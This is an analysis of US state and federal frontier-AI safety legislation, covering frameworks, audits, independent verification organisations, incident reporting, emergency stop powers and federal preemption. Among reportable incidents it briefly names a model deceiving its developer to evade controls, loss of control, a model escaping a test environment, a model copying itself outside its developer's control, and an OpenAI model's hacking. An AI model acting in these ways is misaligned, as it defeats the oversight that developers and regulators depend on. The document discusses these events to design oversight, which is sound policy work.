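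Both registration schemes also charge large developers for the state's costs of administering the law. These costs should be modest at first, since New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If, hypothetically, an office cost $5 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

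The cost of the audit is harder to estimate. Illinois requires auditors who know how to assess frontier developers and have no financial ties to them. Few firms yet meet both conditions, so fees could be high, and employees will also have to spend time helping the auditors. But only a few large companies would pay for an audit, each once a year, so the cost would have to be extraordinary to add noticeably to a figure like CCIA's.

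### Does the strictest state set the national standard?

The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, which would let California, New York and Illinois shape policy for the whole country. This is almost certainly right for some duties. A developer has little reason to keep two incident procedures when the one that meets a 72-hour deadline also satisfies California. If it publishes a detailed framework for New York, people in other states can read it too.

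Illinois's audits may also help New York and California enforce their own laws, even though California lawmakers dropped audits from SB 53. A developer will probably use one framework for all three states, so an Illinois auditor will in effect check a document that the other two also enforce. If the published report describes a serious departure from the framework, the attorneys general of California and New York can use it as evidence in their own cases.

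Other duties apply only within the state that imposes them. New York's registration requirement does not oblige a company to register in California, and Illinois's higher penalties do not apply to violations of California's law. California requires developers to protect whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act does not extend that protection to their employees in New York.

The strictest state has also had less influence on other legislatures than the theory might suggest. California's law was the first, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York gave up its stricter bill to move closer to California's law. Illinois then kept California's text and added audits. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, the Daily Herald described it as part of a push for "a state-driven national framework". So far, most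 of that framework comes from California, and later states have changed a few parts of it.

Thierer's complaint that California and New York dictate to everyone else applies only weakly to these laws, because they do not require developers to train models in a particular way or forbid them to release models.

Thierer's complaint would be much stronger against a rule about the model itself, such as one requiring a "kill switch," because developers would probably build the switch into the model they sell everywhere. Governor Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards of this kind, Spangler reports. She would probably need a new statute, because the office's power to add reporting and publication duties does not obviously extend that far.

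## What the federal bills require of developers

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in June 2026 that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," according to Roll Call. He was criticising Obernolte and Trahan's draft, but his test is also useful for judging the later proposals. The most detailed of these is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the two introduced in July. On most subjects it would require more of developers than any state law does, but it leaves out some state protections and would take a year or more to work fully.

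### From the June draft to the July bill

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, covered job training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier safety. Its frontier safety provisions would have made large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The Commerce Secretary could have set minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A separate section would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers. Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the draft's preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

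The July bill keeps much of that system. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The sponsors also added a power to stop dangerous models and extended the definition of catastrophic risk to cover help with cyber weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

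The July bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower section and changed the list of reportable events. It added deception by a model and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but removed failures of a model's risk-mitigation measures. If users got around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons and nobody was hurt, the June draft would have required the developer to report it. The July bill would require a report only if the failure also amounted to loss of control or another listed event.

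### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in higher tiers as they grow. Each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
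| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | A published safety framework; an annual audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from its own use of its models |
| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

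Under the state laws, a developer is large if its revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. The federal bill would reach some companies that the states treat as small, such as one that earns $30 million a year and has spent $1 billion on AI. But because a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, the bill could miss a laboratory that spends heavily but has almost no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $32 billion. Such a company would stay in the lowest tier until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent on training.

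A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run most of the system and could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. If officials found that models trained with half the threshold amount of computing had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress for a new law. A threshold that can only rise worsens a problem Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047, which is that a computing test could miss smaller but dangerous models.

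### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

Like the state laws, the federal bill requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the framework must cover much the same topics. The bill goes further by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements were demanding, a company could no longer satisfy the law with a very modest framework.

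However, the bill has a drafting flaw that one added sentence would fix. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as "conforming to" the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the section of the bill that tells developers to write a framework lists what it must contain without mentioning those requirements, and the fines are for violations of that section. A court would probably still treat the requirements as binding, since they would otherwise have no purpose, but a developer could argue that it owed no fine for ignoring them.

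In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), consumer and safety groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for compulsory independent audits and for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would require the audits, and it provides for government standards for the document in which a company describes its safety practices, but not for the model itself.

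The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois's law. The first audit could reveal very little, because the bill gives developers the same deadline for publishing a framework and for hiring someone to audit compliance with it.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Wiener's campaign asked for a public body that can read what companies withhold from everyone else, and this requirement would come close to providing one.

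The rules on incidents improve most clearly on the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of critical safety incident in the bill and notes that three require no harm:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft
- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, under the same conditions as in the state laws
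- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about

A developer that discovered a theft of weights with no known victims would not have to report it to California, New York or Illinois. If the federal bill were in force and its reporting system running, the developer would have to report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of discovering it. It would also have to report a break-in even if the intruder had copied nothing.

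The bill does not define loss of control, though. A company whose model got out of a test environment for an hour before being shut down might decide that it had never lost control. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add language on containing models. His proposal followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

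The maximum fine for breaking any of these rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that went a year without a required framework could owe up to $365 million. The highest penalty in the three state laws is $3 million, for a repeated violation. The federal fines also apply to the smallest frontier developers. The states require these developers to report incidents but do not fine them if they fail to do so.

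### How an IVO would assess a developer

The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's overall handling of risk are good enough. None of the three state laws requires anyone to make that judgement.

An IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary. Applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan setting out the tests and methods they would use. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

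Each very large developer would then hire an IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was carrying out the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

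A bad report from an IVO would not by itself stop a release. The bill requires developers to answer the IVO's recommendations but does not directly require developers to follow them. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. A much stricter 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) would have made developers above a computing threshold submit their models to an Energy Department programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

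### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In effect, the IVO would compare two expected values:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

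Suppose a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the IVO expected $50 billion in benefits, the model would pass easily. It would still pass if the chance of that damage were just under 1 in 20.

The test has three weaknesses. It sets no limit on risk, so it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It ignores who gains and who loses, although customers and shareholders would receive much of the benefit and strangers would bear much of the risk. And it compares only total benefit with total risk, so it may not require a safeguard that is clearly worth its price. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the 1-in-1,000 risk, it would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but the model passes without it.

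The estimates would also be very uncertain, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Each IVO would propose its own methods, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

Supporters can fairly reply that no useful technology is free of risk, and that a rule that ignored benefits would forbid almost everything. The Under Secretary could tighten the test through the rules the bill requires on how IVOs conduct assessments, for example by having them assume the worse end of a range. Even a loose test would give officials an outside opinion on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which the three state laws do not. Congress could improve the test considerably by requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

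### Who checks the checkers?

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises its plan for a competitive market of independent verification organisations (IVOs). Competition might encourage better methods, but it could also encourage leniency, because the developer chooses and pays the IVO. To try to counter this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. An IVO would also have good reason to report faults, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

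ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes a more basic objection, that no private market for this work exists yet. ARI would have the government do the checking first and gradually hand it to private assessors if a healthy market develops. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. No company would break the law merely because it could not find an assessor, but the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed no IVOs.

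Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue an IVO. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from all claims for loss caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term taken from a statute that protects suppliers of vaccines and drugs in public-health emergencies. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had ruled on any early motion to dismiss the case. Under the bill, an IVO that followed the Under Secretary's rules could not commit willful misconduct.

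If an IVO carelessly missed an obvious flaw and the model then shut down a city's power grid, businesses that lost money would have no claim against the IVO. People who were injured would have a claim against it only if they could prove wilful misconduct. They could still sue the developer, because the immunity does not cover developers.

There is a strong case for some protection, because a small testing firm could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and few firms would take the work without protection. But the bill protects IVOs more than this requires. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability, or protect only IVOs that had taken reasonable care. The bill also forbids IVOs to make material misrepresentations in their reports but sets no fine for them. Apart from penalties under general laws against lying to the government, the main risk to an IVO would be losing its licence.

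### How the government could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls this provision unique. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that other House members also unveiled a similar "kill switch" bill on 23 July, prompted by an OpenAI model's hacking.

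The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the latest dates would be as follows.

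| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 4 March | The Secretary must have sent a copy to Congress |
| 11 March | The developer's last day to ask for an expedited hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided, if the developer asked on the last day |
| 14 April | The Secretary's last full day to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses at 45 days |
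| 13 July | A final order issued on 14 April lapses at 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence and show that it was adequate, but an officer chosen by the Secretary could preside. The developer could not challenge the evidence in court until there was a final order. The developer could then challenge the order only in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

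A developer might lose the use of its main product for six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would ever consider the evidence, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and would have to lift any order once the danger had passed. This arrangement seems reasonable for a real emergency, since a court case could easily outlast the danger.

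The definition of an emergency is the more serious problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or great damage. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, so a model that might cause a disaster in five years could qualify today. A court might well give "imminent" its ordinary, narrower meaning, but Congress should not leave the question to a court when breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

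An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. It would do little about strangers who had already downloaded or stolen the weights.

No federal official except the Commerce Secretary, not even the president, could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a president from declaring an emergency to shut down a disfavoured company's model without a hearing. But if the Commerce Secretary doubted the danger, as Bullock suggests the present one might, intelligence or homeland-security officials could only try to persuade him. Anthropic's own draft bill would also make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's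 proposed AI safety bill*.

### Where the bill is stronger and weaker than state law

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | The three state laws | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights with no known injury | Report within 72 hours | No report required | Federal |
| Quality of safety frameworks | Minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department | Set by the developer | Federal, if the minimum is demanding |
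| Annual audit | Yes | Illinois only, from 2028 | Federal, except in Illinois |
| Outside judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | For very large developers | No | Federal |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Yes | No | Federal |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | Federal |
| False statements | Banned in transparency reports, if made knowingly | Banned in any material statement about managing catastrophic risk | State |
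| Protection of whistleblowers | No | California and Illinois | State |

The bill's most serious weakness is its lack of protection for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the bill gives them no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports. The system would not cover an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its framework before any incident had occurred, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from dismissing her. The sponsors could restore the whistleblower section from their June draft.

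State laws also apply sooner than most of the July bill's requirements would. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary's main rules would be due by 28 August, and the first frameworks and audits by 1 March 2028. If the first IVO received its licence in December 2027, the largest developers would need to hire one by December 2028, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. The emergency power, the duty to publish transparency reports and the bill's limits on state law would all take effect at once.

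Some people who had criticised the June draft thought the sponsors had struck a good balance. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" while asking for further improvements, according to Capitol Releases. That assessment seems right for the largest developers. By Steinhauser's test, the bill would protect the public better than the state laws in most respects once fully working, but not in the first year or two.

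### The autumn proposals

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had put forward her own framework for frontier AI by early October. Londono gave it a mixed review.

Trahan's revision of 19 November would strengthen the July bill's duties. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, it would create an Office of AI Security, add civil penalties for near misses, and expand incident reporting on critical infrastructure and on deception by models. Near-miss reports would give officials evidence that they largely don't get under the state laws. The revision would also reportedly guarantee IVOs "embedded access" to developers, so the IVOs would depend less on what a company chose to show them.

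The SAFE AI Act outline, published the same day, would similarly require safety frameworks, incident reports, more transparency and an outside check on developers' work, with civil penalties for violations. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This wording is closer to the ordinary meaning of an emergency than the July bill's definition, but Bureau of AI objects that officials will still have to make a judgement under pressure unless the law describes the evidence they need. Congress could list events that would normally justify an order, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

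California's requirements may soon become stricter. On 18 November the state recommended baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown. It also proposed a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to Bureau of AI, Newsom had recently signed bills on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and a register of AI auditors, and the governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the new recommendations from January. If those recommendations become law, the July bill's emergency power and IVO system would no longer go far beyond what California requires.

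## Which state rules each federal proposal would cancel

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have blocked almost every state law on AI. A year later, the FRONTIER Act proposed to cancel state rules on only three subjects. Two outlines published in November 2026 would let states keep stricter laws. The effect of each proposal depends on a few words, some of which are unclear.

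Four state rules help to show the differences:

- SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework
- Illinois's annual outside audit, which starts in 2028
- a chatbot law for minors, which makes companies check users' ages and block content that encourages self-harm
- an invented law, passed in 2027, that makes developers test models trained with less than 10^26 operations before release, to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon

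| Proposal | Safety framework | Outside audit | Chatbot law for minors | Tests of smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, ten-year version | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| June 2026 draft | Cancels it for three years | Cancels it for three years | Keeps most of it | Cancels it for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably cancels it | Probably cancels it | Keeps it | Probably keeps it, unless developers must disclose the results |
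| Trahan's November summary | Keeps it if it is more protective than federal law | Keeps it if it is more protective than federal law | Keeps it | Probably keeps it |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Probably keeps it | Probably keeps it | Probably keeps it | Probably keeps it |

The sponsors of the two November proposals have not published bill text, so the last two rows are less certain than the others.

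### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium, as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use.

Those verbs cover nearly anything a legislature might do about AI. "Automated decision systems" also includes fairly simple software, such as a program that scores loan applications. All four test rules regulate AI, so states could not have enforced any of them during the ten years.

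### The June draft and the line between development and deployment

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was worded more narrowly. For three years, it would have cancelled state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as Roll Call quotes it. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on what happens after deployment, including how companies distribute, offer and use AI products.

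The word "specifically" would have protected laws that apply to everyone. Someone injured by a developer's carelessness could still have sued for negligence, because negligence law is not specific to AI.

But the U.S. House of Representatives' June draft did not limit the clause to frontier models. It defined an AI model as any set of weights calculated by machine learning from training data, whatever its size. A state rule on how a hospital trains a small model to predict which patients will return would therefore have regulated the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the clause far narrower than the moratorium, while Bullock calls its preemption "sweeping". Both descriptions are fair, since the clause covered only development but applied to every AI model.

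The draft would have cancelled the state rules on frameworks and audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's wording could preempt several state laws on developers, including all three frontier laws. Trahan's office preferred to say that the frontier laws would have been "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Developers would have owed similar duties under federal law, and states would have lost the power to change them.

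The chatbot law is a harder case, because many state laws do not separate development from deployment. An age check is part of how a company offers its product, so the state could have kept that requirement. But if the state also required the company to train its model never to encourage self-harm, a court might well have treated that as a rule on development, because it takes effect before release and changes the model itself. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty in hiring-software laws that require a risk assessment before an employer starts using the software.

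Fine-tuning makes it even harder to distinguish developing a model from deploying one. A company that adapts a released model for use in schools is both deploying someone else's model and developing a new version of it.

Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of California's SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI-generated content, and all of the state's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

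The draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the federal office due to receive incident reports, three years after enactment. States would have regained their powers at about the same time. This would have given Congress a strong reason to revisit the law. If Congress failed to act, developers would have had no working federal office to report to, and states would have had to rebuild their rules.

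### Three subjects in the July bill

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act lists the subjects on which states would lose power, and it has no expiry date:

- **Risk transparency:** what a developer discloses about catastrophic risks, its tests for them and its methods of limiting them.
- **Outside checks:** audits, assessments and certification by anyone other than the developer, including any registration or approval that a state requires before release.
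- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents.

On these subjects, no state or city could adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers".

This narrowing would probably leave in place California's training-data disclosure law, its watermarking rule, and a state requirement to test hiring software for bias, since none of them concerns catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the July bill covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. That is mostly right, but the clause on incident reporting goes further.

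The chatbot law is also less likely to be cancelled than it was under the June draft. Section 9 lets states adopt laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm caused by the use of AI, and it mentions age checks, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. Unlike the separate exception for rules on deployers and users, this one applies even if the state places substantive duties on developers over training or release. A state could therefore require a developer to retrain a chatbot that encouraged children to harm themselves, which the June draft might have prevented.

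### What counts as a "new" obligation

SB 53's framework duty and Illinois's audit both fall within the listed subjects. Whether section 9 would cancel them depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define.

California could argue that a "new" obligation is one that a state imposes after Congress passes the bill, which is the most natural meaning of the word. On that reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, but could not add to it. The June draft, by contrast, would have expressly barred states from keeping existing laws in effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

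A developer could answer that section 9 forbids states to "enforce" such requirements as well as to adopt them, which suggests that Congress had existing laws in mind. The sponsors plainly did, since the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is "aimed at" closely related state laws and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. Other states' laws on the same subjects could be canceled too.

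"New" could also mean additional to what federal law requires. A state could then keep a duty that matched the federal one. Illinois might keep most of its audit requirement, which closely resembles the bill's. New York could not use its rulemaking power to require further reports.

These readings lead to very different results:

| State rule | If "new" means later than the federal law | If "new" means additional to federal duties | If section 9 covers existing laws generally |
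|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's framework duty | California keeps it | California keeps the parts that match federal law | California loses it |
| Illinois's audit | Illinois probably keeps it | Illinois keeps most of it | Illinois loses it |
| A 2027 New York rule requiring more incident reports | New York loses it | New York loses it | New York loses it |

Illinois would have a further problem if Congress acted in 2027. It passed its law in 2026, but the law doesn't require developers to hire auditors until 2028. A developer could argue that the requirement is still new because nobody has yet had to comply with it.

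A court would probably read the bill as cancelling existing state laws, as its sponsors intend, because the summary states that aim clearly and the ban on enforcement supports it. But the summary is not part of the statute, and some judges give such documents little weight. Some appeals courts might also resolve the doubt in the states' favour. California would have a respectable case, and developers might spend years not knowing which rules they had to follow. The sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "new" or naming the state laws in the bill.

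### Models below the threshold

The hypothetical 2027 law would require developers to test smaller models before release. Section 9 would not obviously apply if a developer ran the tests itself and kept the results private, because the clause covers outside checks and the disclosure of test results, but not a developer's own testing.

But a legislature would probably want to see the results, and a duty to send them to the state is a disclosure requirement. Section 9 would then apply only if the results concerned "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks that arise from a frontier developer's frontier model. Read literally, this definition means that a model below the computing threshold cannot pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could help someone kill thousands of people. The state could therefore keep its law.

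Developers would point out that section 9 refers throughout to an "AI model", not a frontier model. It also defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, which includes start-ups and universities. Those broad terms would have little purpose if the clause applied only to the largest models.

The state has the better argument, because the bill expressly defines catastrophic risk and the heading of each listed subject begins with "Frontier AI". The opposing reading would also have the odd result of barring states from requiring disclosures about models that the bill does not cover.

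The dispute would matter more over time, because the Under Secretary could raise the threshold. If it rose to 10^27 operations, developers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have federal duties for those models. State legislatures could then require disclosures about the models on the state's reading, but only Congress could fill the gap on the developers' reading.

The wording on incident reports favours developers. Section 9 bars states from requiring reports of safety or security incidents "involving an AI model", and its examples include the theft of weights. That part of the clause doesn't mention catastrophic risk. A state apparently could not require a small developer to report stolen weights, and the bill would not require it either, because the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers.

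The same wording might cancel some state rules on chatbots used by adults. If a state required a chatbot's maker to report suicides linked to it, the maker could argue that these were reports of safety incidents involving an AI model. The state could reply that it was regulating the product's use, which another part of section 9 allows. That reply would probably succeed, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by limiting the clause to catastrophic incidents.

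### What states would keep under the July bill

Section 9 would not cancel a state law that falls outside the three subjects, even if no exception mentions it, so states would keep more power than the sponsors' summary suggests.

The FRONTIER Act does not protect employees who report their company, but it does not stop states from doing so. California's and Illinois's bans on retaliation against whistleblowers would probably survive because they are not rules on developers' disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Employees in states without such laws would gain no protection from the Act.

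States might also keep the power to set safety standards for the models themselves. Section 9 would bar states from making developers disclose how they limit catastrophic risk, but its text does not bar states from making developers limit that risk. For instance, New York could bring back the RAISE Act's original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, or require a means of shutting a model down. It could not require developers to get the state's approval first, because section 9 forbids approval requirements.

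This result is strange for a bill meant to prevent a patchwork, because a ban on release burdens a developer far more than a duty to publish documents. A developer would argue that the state ban obstructs the federal system, and *Geier*, the car-safety case, would give that argument some support. The state would also find its ban hard to enforce without its own reports or audits. Even so, Congress should decide openly whether states may set such standards, because the present wording leaves the decision to a judge.

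Several other powers are clearer:

- **General laws.** States could apply laws that do not target AI developers, such as those on fraud and negligence. If a developer lied to customers about its safety practices, a state could use its ordinary consumer-protection law.
- **Deployers and users.** States could regulate how a landlord, bank or hospital uses AI, through civil-rights and privacy laws among others.
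- **Their own purchases.** States could set rules for the AI they buy. California could apparently refuse to buy models from a company that had no outside audit, although it could not require the audit by law. Few large developers would want to lose that business, so this exception could give a big state some of its influence back.

A state could probably also keep a public register of AI auditors, since the duties would apply to the auditors, but it could not make a developer hire one.

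A different section of the bill would cancel some general state law for IVOs by giving them immunity from lawsuits under state as well as federal law. Section 9 protects general laws only from its own effects, so it would not preserve a negligence claim against an IVO.

### The November proposals and Cantwell's framework

Trahan's November revision would make section 9 a floor, letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She promised the full text in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, and that text will have to specify whether the federal law would cancel state laws that are only equally protective.

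The audit in the July bill is so similar to Illinois's that a court might find the Illinois version no more protective. If the bill cancelled state laws that were only as protective as its own, developers would still be audited every year, but Illinois could no longer enforce its own requirement and could tighten it only after proving that the new version was stronger.

Congress will also have to specify in the text whether courts should compare whole laws or individual rules. New York's law has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as the July bill, but a narrower definition of an incident. If courts compared whole laws, the narrower definition might count against New York's stronger provisions. A rule-by-rule comparison would be easier to apply. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by cancelling only state rules that make it impossible to obey federal ones.

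The SAFE AI Act outline appears to leave the states at least as much power. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "empowering states to adopt stronger protections". A state law on smaller models would fit that description, because it would protect people from models the federal frontier rules did not cover. But "stronger" raises the same questions as "more protective".

It is harder to tell which state rules Senator Cantwell's framework would cancel. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks. In an earlier statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she called the five-year version of the 2025 moratorium a giveaway to technology companies. The committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI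 Executive Order* (2025) records her objection to "overly broad preemption" and her call for a bipartisan national framework. Those earlier views rule out another moratorium but are compatible with either a floor or a narrow ceiling.

### What state attorneys general could do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state that lost its frontier law could still help enforce the federal one. Its attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and could separately opt in to receive IVOs' reports on the largest developers.

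A state attorney general who had opted in could seek the same daily fines as the federal government and ask a court to order compliance. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order against a dangerous model.

If feasible, the state would have to notify federal officials and send them a copy of its complaint before suing. The US attorney general could then join the case and appeal the result. He could also take over the claims by filing his own suit.

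Suppose Illinois sues a developer on 1 June for failing to publish a framework and failing to report stolen weights. On 1 August the US attorney general sues over the framework alone. Illinois's framework claim stops while the federal case continues, but its claim about the weights goes ahead. If the federal case ends without "a binding resolution on the merits", Illinois can resume its framework claim. If the federal government had sued first, Illinois could not have brought the framework claim while the federal case was open.

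The pause sensibly spares a developer from fighting two governments over the same violation, but it also gives a federal administration a way to stop a state suit it dislikes. The US attorney general could bring the same claim and settle it for a small sum. If that settlement counted as a binding resolution, it would probably end the state's claim. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will not need federal permission to sue, and a federal suit under a different statute would not automatically pause hers.

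The bill's opt-in procedure also has a gap. Attorneys general would opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations and sets no deadline. An Under Secretary who wanted to keep the states out could delay writing them. The states could argue that the right to opt in does not depend on the regulations, but a developer would surely use their absence as a defence. Congress could close the gap by letting attorneys general opt in by letter.

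### The gap before the federal rules start

Section 9 sets no effective date, so it would take effect on the day the bill became law, as federal statutes normally do. The states would lose their powers at once, while many federal duties would start months later. If section 9 covered existing laws and Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the gaps would be as follows.

| Duty | State rule affected | Federal duty starts | Gap |
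|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California and New York, already in force | By 1 March 2028 | Up to a year |
| Register with the government | New York and Illinois, already in force | 1 March 2028 | A year |
| Report incidents to a safety office | All three states, already in force | When the federal reporting system opens, due by 28 August 2027 | Up to 180 days, if officials meet the deadline |
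| Hire an outside auditor | Illinois, due to start on 1 January 2028 | By 1 March 2028 | Up to two months |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | All three states, already in force | 1 March 2027 | None |

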